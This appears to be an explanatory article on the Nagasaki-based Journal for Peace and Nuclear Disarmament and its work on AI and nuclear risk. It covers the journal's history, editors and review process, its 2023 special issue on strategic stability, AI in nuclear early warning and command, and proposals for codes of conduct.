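# The Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament on AI and nuclear risk

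## What is the journal, and what is it for?

The Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament (J-PAND) is an English-language academic journal about how to reduce and eventually abolish nuclear weapons. The Research Center for Nuclear Weapons Abolition at Nagasaki University (RECNA) edits it, and the British company Taylor & Francis publishes it online, free to read. Its contributors include practitioners as well as scholars in the humanities, natural sciences and social sciences. Artificial intelligence has been one of its themes from the start, and in 2023 the journal published a special issue on AI and nuclear stability.

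### Why Nagasaki University founded it

The United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. The city's medical college stood about 550 metres from the centre of the explosion, and some 900 of its teachers, students and staff died. The college later became part of Nagasaki University. Shigeru Katamine, a medical researcher who was the university's president from 2008 to 2017, told this story in the journal's foreword, *J-PAND and Nagasaki University* (2018).

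By Katamine's account, the university studied the bomb mainly as a medical problem for decades. An institute that opened in 1962 tracked leukaemia among the survivors, then solid cancers, and found that some illnesses appeared more than fifty years after exposure. He admits that the university lagged on the politics of disarmament, largely because it had no group of specialists in politics, law or sociology. He dates the change to Barack Obama's speech in Prague in April 2009, which called for a world without nuclear weapons. In April 2012 the university opened RECNA, which he describes as the first research body in the world with nuclear weapons abolition in its name.

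RECNA takes public positions as well as doing research and teaching. Its director, Fumihiko Yoshida, is also the journal's editor-in-chief. In a 2019 mission statement on the *About RECNA* page, he wrote that the centre would work towards a denuclearised Northeast Asia and a security framework that does not rely on nuclear deterrence. During the fighting over Iran in March 2026, the centre warned in its *Call for Immediate Ceasefire from Both the United States/Israel and Iran* (2026) that the attacks could lead nuclear-armed states to rely more on their arsenals.

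The journal grew out of the events of 2017. That July, 122 states voted at the United Nations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which bans the weapons for the states that join it. The nuclear-armed states and Japan stayed away. North Korea was testing warheads and missiles, and early in 2018 the US Department of Defense published a nuclear policy that allowed a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. Katamine thought the university should offer specialists everywhere a place to share findings and argue, and in September 2017 the university signed a contract with Taylor & Francis.

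His successor, Shigeru Kohno, opened the journal's website on 6 December 2017 with the first papers already online. In his launch message (2017), Kohno said he hoped above all to give younger researchers, and those in Asia and the Pacific, somewhere to publish. The university's *Launch of Online Academic Publication Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament* notes that it was Taylor & Francis's first journal on disarmament and non-proliferation in Asia. The first full issue came out in May 2018 with articles on the ban treaty and on "no first use", a state's promise not to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict. Yoshida told Asia Research News that "nobody can evade this issue", pointing to North Korea's programme and the new American policy.

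### A journal with a cause

The journal's mission is to further disarmament, according to its page *About this journal*. The page opens with a line from the city of Nagasaki's 2017 Peace Declaration, to the effect that the nuclear threat will last as long as states claim to need nuclear weapons for their security. The editors invite proposals for reaching three goals.

One is the rapid implementation of Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges parties to pursue disarmament negotiations. RECNA's figures may explain why the editors want more speed. Keiko Nakamura, an associate editor of the journal, reports in the September 2025 newsletter that opens with Krasny's *Greetings upon Taking Office* (2025) that the world's total stock of warheads has fallen by about 30% since 2013. But much of that fall consists of old American and Russian warheads that were already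 out of service. The number that states have deployed or hold ready for deployment has risen since 2018 and stood at 9,615 in June 2025.

The journal also aims to promote the norms of the TPNW, even though it is edited by a Japanese national university and Japan's government has declined to join the treaty. Japan relies on the American "nuclear umbrella", a promise by the United States to defend its ally with nuclear weapons if need be. Like Japan, the United States and Russia remain outside the treaty, which has been in force since 2021. *What Is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), a programme by the local broadcaster KTN Television Nagasaki, explained this ahead of the treaty's first review conference, due to open on 30 November 2026.

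The remaining goal is a new global regime for governing nuclear activities, one that would make it easier to eliminate nuclear weapons. This goal is much vaguer because the editors specify no institution or treaty text, so an author could propose almost anything under it.

The journal's scope is wider than these goals. It also covers arms control and non-proliferation, nuclear energy, the role of civil society, and policy tools based on the humanitarian case against nuclear weapons. The editors say they want to include voices from states without nuclear weapons, especially in the global south. They ask for analysis of "the risks associated with reliance on nuclear deterrence", but not of its benefits. Katamine's foreword was a little more open. He wanted articles on the usefulness and limits of deterrence and on how its risks compare with its benefits, although he too stressed the danger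 of relying on it too much. An author who believes that deterrence keeps the peace is free to submit, but would be writing against the journal's stated purpose. Taylor & Francis and the university both state that the opinions in the journal belong to its authors.

### How an article gets in

The editors first screen every manuscript, then send those that pass to at least two independent experts. The review is double-anonymised, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Besides research papers, the journal publishes commentaries, conference reports, interviews and book reviews.

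Not every article in J-PAND has to be peer-reviewed, although the editors describe peer review on the journal's page as the rule for every manuscript that passes the screening. In their *Call for Package Proposals for Special Issues*, which covers guest-edited issues, Yoshida and the managing editor, Hibiki Yamaguchi, class commentaries as "non-refereed". They say a special issue should contain five to ten papers, more than half of them peer-reviewed. Anyone who cites a J-PAND article on AI should therefore check which kind it is, since a commentary may have had no outside reviewer.

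Guest editors choose the theme of these issues, approach possible authors, comment on drafts, suggest reviewers and write an introduction, all without a fee. They do not have access to the submission system, and the editor-in-chief makes the final decisions on authors, reviewers and acceptance in consultation with them. When the journal covers a new subject, an outside specialist can therefore bring in a group of authors whom RECNA's staff might never have found, while RECNA keeps its veto.

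The journal normally appears in June and December, but the schedule can slip. RECNA did not announce the second issue of volume 8, due in December 2025, until February 2026. That issue had 16 articles and a special theme of biological threats, so the journal's special themes can extend beyond nuclear weapons.

The journal is free to read and to publish in. Its page includes a warning that authors "may be asked to pay" a publishing charge, but Yoshida and Yamaguchi state in their call that the journal does not require one. The University of Melbourne's *Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament* listing, updated in June 2026, also classes the journal as "diamond" open access, meaning that neither readers nor authors pay. Free publishing matters for a journal that hopes to hear from the global south, because a fee would fall hardest on authors without a wealthy university to support them.

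### Who runs it

Before joining the university, Yoshida was a journalist and deputy director of the editorial board of the *Asahi Shimbun*, one of Japan's national newspapers. He holds a doctorate in international public policy. He has edited the journal since its first issue and became director of RECNA in April 2019, succeeding Tatsujiro Suzuki, a nuclear engineer and former vice chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission.

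The board list on the journal's page dates from May 2024 and may be out of date. Yoshida still appears to be editor-in-chief. The centre gives him that title on its *RECNA Staff* page, which includes a professor who arrived in April 2025, and Nagasaki University (2026) named him as RECNA's director in a press notice that January. It is less clear whether Yamaguchi is still managing editor. He held the post in 2018 and 2024, and his name is on a call for special issues with a June 2025 deadline, but RECNA now lists him as a visiting researcher without mentioning the journal. Of the four associate editors in the 2024 list, Kazuko Hikawa and Kimiaki Kawai are now RECNA's vice directors, Nakamura is an associate professor there, and Suzuki has become a visiting professor.

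Besides this Nagasaki core, the 2024 list has eleven editors and a thirteen-member advisory board. The editors include M.V. Ramana of the University of British Columbia, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center in China, and Rebecca Johnson of the Acronym Institute in Britain. The advisers include Frank von Hippel of Princeton, George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, and Alexey Arbatov of the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Russia, along with former diplomats and UN officials. The membership has changed very little since the journal began. A March 2018 list, still on the journal's page at the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a partner of the journal, has the same thirteen advisers and ten of the eleven editors.

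The boards include members from rival powers, with people from the United States, Russia and China, but they represent the global south less well. Brazil, Sri Lanka and Mongolia each have one adviser, but nobody on either board has a listed affiliation in Africa, the Middle East, India or Pakistan.

### Six terms from nuclear strategy

Readers of the journal's articles on AI need some vocabulary, which is easiest to explain with two imaginary rivals, A and B, both armed with nuclear missiles.

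Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Country A leaves country B's cities alone because A's leaders expect to lose their own cities in return. This only works if B could still retaliate after A's worst possible attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. Submarines are the usual example, because a submarine that A cannot find can still fire even if A destroys every silo and airfield in B.

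Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear powers have no incentive to start an armed conflict with each other. If A and B each have submarines that the other cannot find, neither can expect to gain from starting a war, however bad their relations are. Scholars dispute the definition, and some use the term more narrowly. Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the temptation to strike first or escalate once a crisis has begun. Suppose that B has no submarines and keeps all its missiles in silos that A can hit. In a crisis, B's generals have a reason to fire before they lose their missiles. A's generals know this and so have a reason to fire even sooner, which makes the crisis unstable even if neither side wants a war.

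Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, computers and communication links through which leaders get warnings, make decisions and send orders to their nuclear forces. Writers often call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. It includes the chain that carries a president's launch order to a submarine crew, with the codes that prove the order is genuine. It also includes early warning, the satellites, radars and analysts that detect a possible missile attack and report it. For instance, a satellite might pick up the heat of a rocket engine, and some minutes later a radar either finds the missile or doesn't. If the alarm is false, somebody has to work that out before the leaders act on it.

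### Why a disarmament journal takes up AI

Each of these arrangements depends on information and time, and AI could change both. Software that could find hidden submarines or mobile missile launchers in sensor data well enough would weaken the second-strike capability on which deterrence rests. Software that interprets warning data might catch false alarms or produce them. AI is therefore relevant to a journal that sets out to study the risks of relying on deterrence. The aims and scope on the journal's page do not mention AI, but in the foreword Katamine named the effect of technologies such as AI and robotics on future security as one of three themes for the journal, along with humanitarian policy tools and the limits of deterrence.

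RECNA has since made the subject part of its own research. It signed a cooperation agreement with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in September 2024, and in January 2026 the two held a conference in Geneva with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The programme, which RECNA published on its *What's New* page (2026), began with a session on how AI, cyber capabilities and space technology might interact with nuclear weapons and raise the risk of escalation. A later session covered how the treaties on biological and chemical weapons have dealt with technical change. That suggests a second motive, less related to deterrence. People who work on disarmament have tried for decades to write rules for dangerous technologies that keep developing after a treaty is signed, and AI poses a similar problem.

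The journal exists to make the case for abolishing nuclear weapons, and that case is stronger if AI makes deterrence more fragile. If AI instead makes warning systems more reliable or gives leaders more time to decide, it weakens one of the arguments against living with nuclear weapons. Authors who study the risks of deterrence have to take both possibilities seriously, but the journal's aims encourage them more to look for ways AI makes deterrence fragile.

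## What did the 2023 special issue conclude about AI and nuclear stability?

The journal's 2023 special issue, "Strategic Stability in the 21st Century" (volume 6, issue 1), reached no joint conclusion about AI. Its official theme was strategic stability as a whole, but two of its four main articles cover military AI, one of them exclusively. The two articles reach similar conclusions, and both attribute much of the danger to what leaders believe the technology can do.

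### A vague concept under strain

The guest editor was Ulrich Kühn, an arms control researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg (IFSH). He had been unhappy with the idea of strategic stability for some time, and in *Strategic Stability in the 21st Century* (Kühn 2021) he wrote that the concept needed rethinking to involve all the relevant actors and meet new technological challenges. IFSH's *Call for Papers* for the special issue, which Kühn at that time planned to publish in 2022, invited papers on where the concept came from, how technical change affects it, and whether allies without nuclear weapons could support or derail it. By the time the issue appeared, Russia had invaded Ukraine and suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States.

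In his introduction to the issue, *Strategic Stability in the 21st Century: An Introduction* (2023), Kühn calls strategic stability a "fuzzy" concept. Governments have contributed to the vagueness. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), a Washington think tank, counted 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the 2010 US nuclear policy review, which did not define them. People use "strategic stability" in at least three senses. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to fire nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A broader sense is the absence of war between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is harmony across a whole region or the world.

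Analysts who agree about everything an AI system does can still disagree about whether it threatens stability, because they define stability differently. Suppose that software helps country A's non-nuclear missiles find country B's tanks. An analyst who uses the narrowest definition may see no problem, since neither side has gained a reason to fire a nuclear weapon first. An analyst who uses the broader definition would worry, because A now has a better chance of winning a conventional war and so more reason to start one.

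Kühn also argues that the condition itself is under pressure from the growing number of nuclear powers that matter, new technologies, a worsening crisis in arms control and a growing acceptance of "softer" norms. The crisis in arms control has since deepened. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the US-Russian treaty expired in February 2026 and that the United States now faces two major nuclear rivals, Russia and China.

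Two of the articles concern diplomacy between two pairs of states. According to IFSH's *Strategic Stability in the 21st Century* page, Sarah Bidgood examines how Washington and Moscow could clarify the goals and means of strategic stability, and David Santoro asks whether talks on crisis management could overcome China's refusal to discuss nuclear arms control.

### How governments talk about military AI

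In *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It*, Nadibaidze and Miotto (2023) argue that AI's effect on deterrence depends partly on what policymakers believe about AI and about how other states intend to use it. Most earlier research worked out the effect from the technology's characteristics, such as its speed or its errors, an approach they consider incomplete.

This is a constructivist argument. Constructivists in international relations hold that weapons and armies get much of their political meaning from ideas, such as who counts as a friend. The article's title adapts a famous one by the constructivist Alexander Wendt, "Anarchy is what states make of it". Wendt's best-known example is that five North Korean warheads worry Americans more than five hundred British ones, although the British ones could do far more damage.

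Even AI that hardly works could put two countries in more danger this way. Suppose A announces poor submarine-tracking software, and B cannot inspect it. If B trusts A, or doubts the announcement, nothing happens. But if B sees A as an enemy and believes the claim, B's generals may fear for their second-strike capability and make their missiles quicker to launch. A's satellites detect the change, and A's leaders wonder what B is planning.

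Something similar has happened with missile defence. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new Russian nuclear delivery systems as an answer to American defences, and the Pentagon then cited Russia's programme to justify developing its own arsenal. It hardly mattered whether the American defences could ever have stopped a large Russian attack.

Nadibaidze and Miotto test their idea on official American statements from 2014 to 2023 and Russian ones from 2017 to 2023. The American material starts with the Defense Innovation Initiative, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced in November 2014, and includes Donald Trump's 2019 executive order on AI. For Russia, they use presidential decrees, Putin's appearances at AI conferences, remarks by ministers, and a paper on AI weapons that Russia submitted to UN talks in March 2023.

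The authors conclude that the US and Russian governments both present their competitors' AI as a threat. They link this to distrust between the two countries and a general sense of competition, which is evident in the documents. Trump's order is titled "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and in August 2021 Russia's defence ministry said it was certain that Russia could lead in the field. A government that believes it is in a race has little reason to describe its competitor's progress as harmless.

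The two governments mean different things by stability, which affects how they see AI. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2013 that Washington mostly used the term in its narrowest sense. Russian policy treats it more broadly. The decree on nuclear deterrence that Putin signed in June 2020 lists drones and hypersonic weapons, which are very fast and manoeuvrable missiles, among the dangers that Russia's nuclear forces are meant to deter. On that view, American AI in conventional weapons is already a nuclear matter. An American official who sees the same AI as a way to guide drones better may not understand why Russia is alarmed.

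A later article, *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that if two states understand deterrence differently, the AI that supports their decisions will reflect those different assumptions, and each state will find the other harder to predict. Misunderstandings that now appear in speeches could therefore end up in the systems that advise leaders during a crisis.

### What official statements can show

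Official statements are weak evidence of what a military has deployed, because ministers speak to impress voters, win budgets or frighten enemies. Chatham House's *Military applications of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, said Russia needed to put AI into the weapons that would shape its future armed forces. That is an order or a hope, and it doesn't show which weapons had AI in them. In January 2023 Shoigu promised to use AI to improve the armed forces' command and communications system. It is unclear from this promise whether that included the nuclear forces, which an American analyst would badly want to know.

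Other evidence casts doubt on the confident Russian statements. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, found that war losses and sanctions were slowing Russia's AI development somewhat, but thought Russia was still likely to use AI in the command of its nuclear forces. Someone who studied only speeches could easily overestimate the Russian programme and overlook its most dangerous part, the likely use of AI in nuclear command.

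Comparing the two countries is also hard because the United States publishes rules, while much of the Russian material consists of speeches and news agency reports of what a minister said. War on the Rocks (2024) lists an American policy on autonomous weapons from 2012, updated in 2023, a set of ethical principles from 2020, and a formal promise in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for any use of nuclear weapons. Lawyers and several departments review a policy document before publication, but a speech may reflect the speaker's mood. Some of the difference between American and Russian "discourse" could therefore be a difference between types of text.

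Russian experts are also divided among themselves. The European Leadership Network, a London-based think tank, commissioned a bibliography for its survey *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). The bibliography took its material on early warning and nuclear command mainly from military journals, and its material on strategic stability and arms control mostly from international relations journals, which have a separate group of authors. Outsiders may learn little from the diplomats' language about what the engineers are building. Nadibaidze's earlier study for FPRI, *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), used a wider range of sources: press reports, academic articles, think tank papers and official statements.

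None of this ruins the argument, since Nadibaidze and Miotto are writing about beliefs. Rivals hear public statements, which can cause fear even when they are false. But governments also have spies and secret assessments, and an official may call Chinese or Russian AI a grave threat in public while reading a reassuring report in private. Nadibaidze and Miotto can document only the beliefs that officials express in public. Showing that the language changes behaviour would require tracing a particular statement to a particular decision, such as a new weapons programme or a higher alert level, and the documents needed to do that are mostly secret.

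Beliefs also have limits as an explanation. If A's submarine-tracking software worked, B's submarines would be at risk whether or not B had heard of it. Beliefs matter most before a war, when neither side can test the other's claims, but once fighting starts, the actual quality of the software matters a great deal.

If mistaken fears are part of the problem, governments can reduce the danger without first agreeing on what AI can do. Nadibaidze and Miotto cite two papers on confidence-building measures for military AI, one from the UN's disarmament research institute. These measures are modest steps, such as exchanging information or holding regular talks, that make a rival's conduct easier to understand. They are easier to agree on than a treaty, but a government that thinks its rival is lying will learn little from the rival's briefings.

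### Did technology make Russia overconfident?

Marina Favaro and Heather Williams study a different mistake. In *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), they ask how new technologies affect escalation in a crisis and whether they make nuclear use more likely. They use one case, the war in Ukraine. Their argument has several steps:

1. Before the invasion, new technologies gave Russia a false sense of supremacy.
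2. This made an attack look cheaper than it was.
3. The technologies then largely failed to win battles.
4. Moscow fell back on nuclear weapons and nuclear threats.
5. A Russia with weakened conventional forces may rely on them even more after the war.

One conclusion in the 2023 special issue is that the risk of escalation comes from how AI technologies change leaders' estimates of what they would lose by launching an offensive or escalating, not from the technologies themselves.

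The article builds on a study that Favaro wrote for King's College London, *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (2021). Only her name is on the cover, but in a talk recorded by the University of Oxford (2021) she said that she had conducted it with Williams. They looked at ten technologies that might affect crisis stability within ten years. Experts rated them, and Favaro used machine learning to group those with similar risks. Favaro (2021), in *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability*, describes the four groups that resulted:

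| Group | Technologies | Expected effect in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Distort | Deepfakes; jamming and faking of satellite signals | Corrupt the information that leaders rely on |
| Compress | AI-powered cyber operations; hypersonic missiles; anti-satellite weapons; spacecraft that manoeuvre close to others; robot swarms | Leave less time to decide |
| Thwart | Directed energy weapons, such as lasers | Blunt a nuclear attack, which may also weaken a rival's ability to retaliate |
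| Illuminate | AI for intelligence and surveillance; small satellites | Give leaders better information |

AI appears in several of these groups, and its effects differ. Favaro considered the distorting technologies the most worrying, because they are easy to use and could do great harm. She thought AI for surveillance could make a crisis safer, provided nuclear powers promise not to target each other's nuclear command systems. So whether AI is good or bad for stability is probably too broad a question.

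The war in Ukraine made it possible to compare such forecasts with what happened. They were right that deepfakes would be easy to use. In *False Sense of Supremacy*, Favaro and Williams attribute Russia's use of deepfakes to their low price and to Russia's long experience of information operations. But the damage was limited. When a fake video in March 2022 showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender, Ukrainians exposed it almost at once. The paper also mentions the Lancet, a small Russian drone that crashes into its target. Its makers advertised it as "highly autonomous", and the Russian military admitted using it in June 2022. But an advertisement, like a minister's speech, is poor evidence of what the drone's software did in battle.

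Other studies support their claim that new technology disappointed Russia. *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman 2022) found that the cyber operations apparently had little military effect. It gave several probable reasons, including Russia's own limitations, good defence by Ukraine and its partners, and the particular circumstances of this war. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog of War* (Kunertova and Herzog 2024) examined hypersonic missiles, cheap commercial drones and publicly available intelligence. As its title indicates, it argued that new tools changed the uncertainty of battle without removing it.

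The claim about overconfidence is harder to establish. Russia plainly expected an easier war, but the reason could have been bad intelligence about Ukraine's will to fight, or a belief that the West would do little. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Beyond the Hype* (2026) recalls that Russia expected to win control of the air quickly and never did, and adds that such mistakes are not unusual in the history of war. Air forces are about a century old, so a mistake about air power doesn't show that emerging technology misled anyone. To support the claim, Favaro and Williams would need evidence that Putin and his generals counted on new weapons in particular when they decided to invade, and outsiders have very little access to those discussions.

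The timing of Russia's nuclear threats only partly fits the argument. On the first day of the invasion, Putin threatened countries that might interfere, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. Nobody yet knew how badly the campaign would go, so these early threats look more like an attempt to keep NATO out than a response to failed technology. His threat of September 2022 fits much better, because it came just after Ukraine had routed Russian troops in the Kharkiv region. Russia's army was advancing in November 2024, when Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to allow nuclear use in more circumstances. That revision fits the authors' forecast of greater reliance on nuclear weapons better than it fits their explanation.

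A leader who correctly sees that his army is weak has a reason to remind people of his missiles, so battlefield failure can lead to nuclear threats without any false belief. Favaro and Williams's emphasis on perception therefore explains the start of the war better than what followed. Krause (2025), reviewing research on technology and stability, warns that studies sometimes move too quickly from a weapon's immediate effects to its strategic consequences, which also depend on arms control, leaders' beliefs and the habits of organisations. That warning applies here, because a missile's poor performance is several steps away from a decision to threaten nuclear war.

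### How much can one war prove?

If Favaro and Williams are right about Russia, a state can overrate its technology, attack, fail and then make nuclear threats. Finding out how often this happens would take more than a single war. It would require a comparison with leaders who believed their technology was superior but did not attack, and with those who attacked and turned out to be right. In 1991 the United States expected its precision weapons to defeat Iraq quickly, and they did. Confidence in technology made that war look easier too, but it did not lead to a nuclear crisis.

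Ukraine is also an odd case for a theory of strategic stability because it has no nuclear weapons. The nuclear danger lay mainly between Russia and Ukraine's Western supporters, who were not fighting Russia directly. The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 would be a useful second case, since both have nuclear weapons and used drones and missiles.

The evidence also comes from early in the war. The journal received the manuscript in October 2022 and accepted it in May 2023, fifteen months into the war. By 2024 CNAS was reporting that Russia was adding AI to drones and other weapons, so the judgment that new technology had largely failed may not hold for later years. The manuscript also predates ChatGPT's release, and the debate has since shifted towards large language models and other advanced AI, as Horowitz (2026) describes in an essay on AI and strategic stability.

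Favaro and Williams caution readers not to relax just because technology fell short of Russia's expectations. They point to new actors, new routes to escalation and less time for decisions. This is sensible, but it qualifies their own conclusion, because a weapon that gives leaders ten minutes to decide instead of thirty would raise the risk even if everyone understood it perfectly.

They recommend more inclusive approaches to risk reduction and arms control, with more attention to behaviour than to capabilities. The old treaties limited capabilities by counting missiles and launchers, but software cannot be counted from a satellite. A rule about behaviour, such as a promise not to attack another state's nuclear command system, avoids that problem. However, such a rule usually starts as a political promise that a government can drop when it likes. Kühn had listed the growing acceptance of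 "softer" norms among the pressures on stability. The special issue thus contains a disagreement, or at least a trade-off, because the rules best suited to AI may be the kind whose spread worries its editor.

### Fear of a rival and faith in oneself

Both articles treat perception as a cause of danger, but they describe nearly opposite errors. Nadibaidze and Miotto are concerned with governments that see a threat in a rival's AI, while Favaro and Williams describe a government that overestimated its own technology. The first error can lead to inadvertent escalation. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes this as escalation that a state did not expect its own actions to cause, probably because they crossed a rival's threshold. One state might put its forces on alert out of fear, meaning only to protect them, and its rival might take this as preparation for an attack. In the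 second case, a leader deliberately chooses war but misjudges the losses it will bring.

The errors also call for different remedies. A frightened rival needs reassurance that the other side's AI is limited and under human control, while an overconfident one needs to learn that its target is stronger than it looks. If a government faces both, a show of strength that discourages the overconfident rival may alarm the frightened one. Letting rivals see into military AI programmes would help with some errors but could make others worse.

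More recent work still examines perception but ties it more closely to hardware. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) treats perceptions as one way AI affects deterrence, alongside AI's reliability inside nuclear command. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) note that fears about new technology grew after states had used it, as with Russia's cyberattacks on Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine, so leaders' beliefs are partly a response to events.

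Horowitz suggests that second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack, might keep both errors in check. He criticises much of the earlier research for assuming that uncertainty about AI must make matters worse. He argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. A country with well-hidden submarines can wait to see whether a rival's boasts about its AI are true, while one whose missiles all sit in known silos may feel that it can't wait.

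## What has the journal said about AI in nuclear command and early warning?

J-PAND seems to have published little directly on AI in nuclear command and early warning. Web searches for its articles on AI, command and control, cyber attack, false alarms, launch on warning, emerging technologies and hotlines found only one whose main subject is nuclear command, a 2025 article by the lawyer Emily Crawford. Keyword searches miss some articles, so there may well be others. Nadibaidze and Miotto's article is relevant, but it studies what governments say about AI, not how warning systems work. Most of the journal's other relevant material comes from its projects on East Asia, which are mainly about governments misreading each other and mention AI only in passing.

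### How a warning becomes a decision

The American nuclear command system includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025). But the basic sequence is simple. Sensors detect something, a warning centre compares the reports, advisers brief a leader, the leader decides, and an order goes out to the forces. If the attack comes from another continent, all this has to happen in about half an hour.

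AI could be used at the first stage, early warning, to analyse sensor data. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook a weather effect for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false. Software trained on many more images might not make that mistake. But it would have no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from, only tests and simulations, and might fail in a new situation. An enemy could also feed it false signals.

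Next, the warning centre combines the reports. According to the analyst Bruce Blair, the North American warning command during the Cold War in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about how likely an attack was, and any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a tense period, when intelligence already pointed to danger, one faulty sensor could therefore have triggered such a warning. AI could weigh the evidence more carefully, or it could hide the same flaw in a single score that nobody questions.

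Some false alarms start inside the warning centre. The Arms Control Association recounts how a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980 because computers were showing 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski later said that he was a minute away from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned that the report was false. The fault was in the warning centre's computers, so software that checked the display against the raw sensor data might have helped, but better analysis of satellite images would not have.

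Advisers then have to explain what the warning means. In 1995 Russian radars detected a real rocket, but it was a Norwegian scientific one. Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was already active before his officers worked this out. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. An AI assistant might have found it in seconds, but advisers may trust such an assistant too much, which researchers call automation bias, or ignore it when it is right.

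Finally, AI could help transmit orders by routing messages around damaged links or spotting intruders in the network. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never otherwise, a requirement that specialists call the "always/never dilemma". Software that helps orders get through serves the "always" side, but it also gives attackers something new to exploit.

### How much should a leader trust an alarm?

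An example with invented numbers shows why the danger of false alarms is so hard to eliminate. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose also that the warning system sounds very good: it detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on only 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years.

Over 100 million such days, there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. So the chance that any one alarm is real is 99 out of 10,099, or about 1%. The table also shows the effect of changing each assumption separately.

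| Invented case, over 100 million days | Alarms from real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| AI cuts false alarms tenfold | 99 | 1,000 | About 9% |
| A crisis makes attack 100 times likelier | 9,900 | 10,000 | About 50% |
| A separate sensor must confirm the alarm | 98 | 100 | About 50% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold would be a great improvement, but ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. An alarm would also come only about once in 270 years, so the people on duty would never have seen one before and might be more inclined to believe it.

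In the crisis case the equipment is the same, but the alarm is much more believable because an attack was already more likely. A leader would be right to take it more seriously. However, the likelihood of attack in a crisis is a guess, no matter how good the sensors are.

The last row assumes that the extra sensor detects 99% of attacks and confirms only 1 in 100 false alarms. The result holds only if the two sensors make mistakes independently. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, or if two models learned from the same simulations, both readings may be wrong at the same time, and the confirmation would be much weaker evidence of an attack than it seems.

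Real systems also produce many minor alarms that never reach a leader. The Center for Defense Information, an American research group, counted 20,784 false indications of missile attack from 1977 through 1984, or about seven a day. Staff dismissed nearly all of them as routine. AI might help a lot at this level, where people have time to check its work.

### Crawford's rules for nuclear command

Crawford (2025) notes in *The Need for an International law-Informed Code of Conduct* that no treaty governs how a state organises its nuclear command. In some countries one leader can order a launch, while in others two senior officials must agree. Old analogue equipment is often used alongside new digital systems, and she argues that this mixture can cause errors and give hackers a way in.

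Crawford thinks a treaty is unlikely, so she proposes a voluntary code of fifteen rules. Six cover existing international law and nine describe good practice. They include separate communications for nuclear forces, secure hotlines, and a ban on attacking another state's nuclear command system in reprisal. Two rules deal with AI in Crawford (2026), an updated version that the Nautilus Institute posted in March. Rule 7 requires at least two people to agree to any launch and advises against replacing either with AI "at present". Rule 14 keeps humans in the decision chain and forbids leaving a launch decision to AI, with no such time limit.

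She draws on legal texts and earlier research on nuclear command, and doesn't test any AI systems. She argues that AI is imperfect, is prone to bias and lacks situational awareness, and she cites the Petrov incident. That incident gives her rule only limited support, because one officer's good judgment doesn't show that people usually judge well. Brzezinski, by contrast, was ready to recommend retaliation.

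A bigger weakness is that Rule 14 covers only the decision to launch. A president could follow it fully while looking at a screen on which AI had already sorted the sensor reports and ranked the options. The worked example suggests that much of the danger arises earlier, when somebody decides how much to trust an alarm.

Crawford models her proposal on the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, under which states give notice of missile and space launches. It has 144 subscribers, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India, which she takes as a sign that nuclear powers might accept a similar code for command systems. But compliance with such a code would be harder to verify, because other countries can check a missile launch against its notice but cannot see whether a command centre uses AI. A government would therefore risk very little by signing the new code and ignoring it.

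### What the East Asian projects add

The journal's 2024 feature on Northeast Asia came out of a three-year project by RECNA, the Nautilus Institute and two partner organisations. The participants wrote 30 "use cases", scenarios in which somebody uses nuclear weapons between 2025 and 2030. A common cause was one side misreading the other's actions, capabilities or resolve. Many scenarios also involved late or missing communication, sometimes within a single country's armed forces. The project recommended more hotlines and more openness about stockpiles, deployments and doctrine.

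The project's article on how a Korean crisis might turn nuclear briefly discusses AI. Its authors call the use of AI inevitable, but ominous when combined with a belief that decisions must be extremely fast. Defence against missiles may require action within minutes, and defence against cyber attack within milliseconds. The authors suggest that this demand for speed may favour escalation. Their worry is plausible, but a scenario can only show how a disaster might happen, not how likely it is, and they call estimating the likelihoods "a dubious activity".

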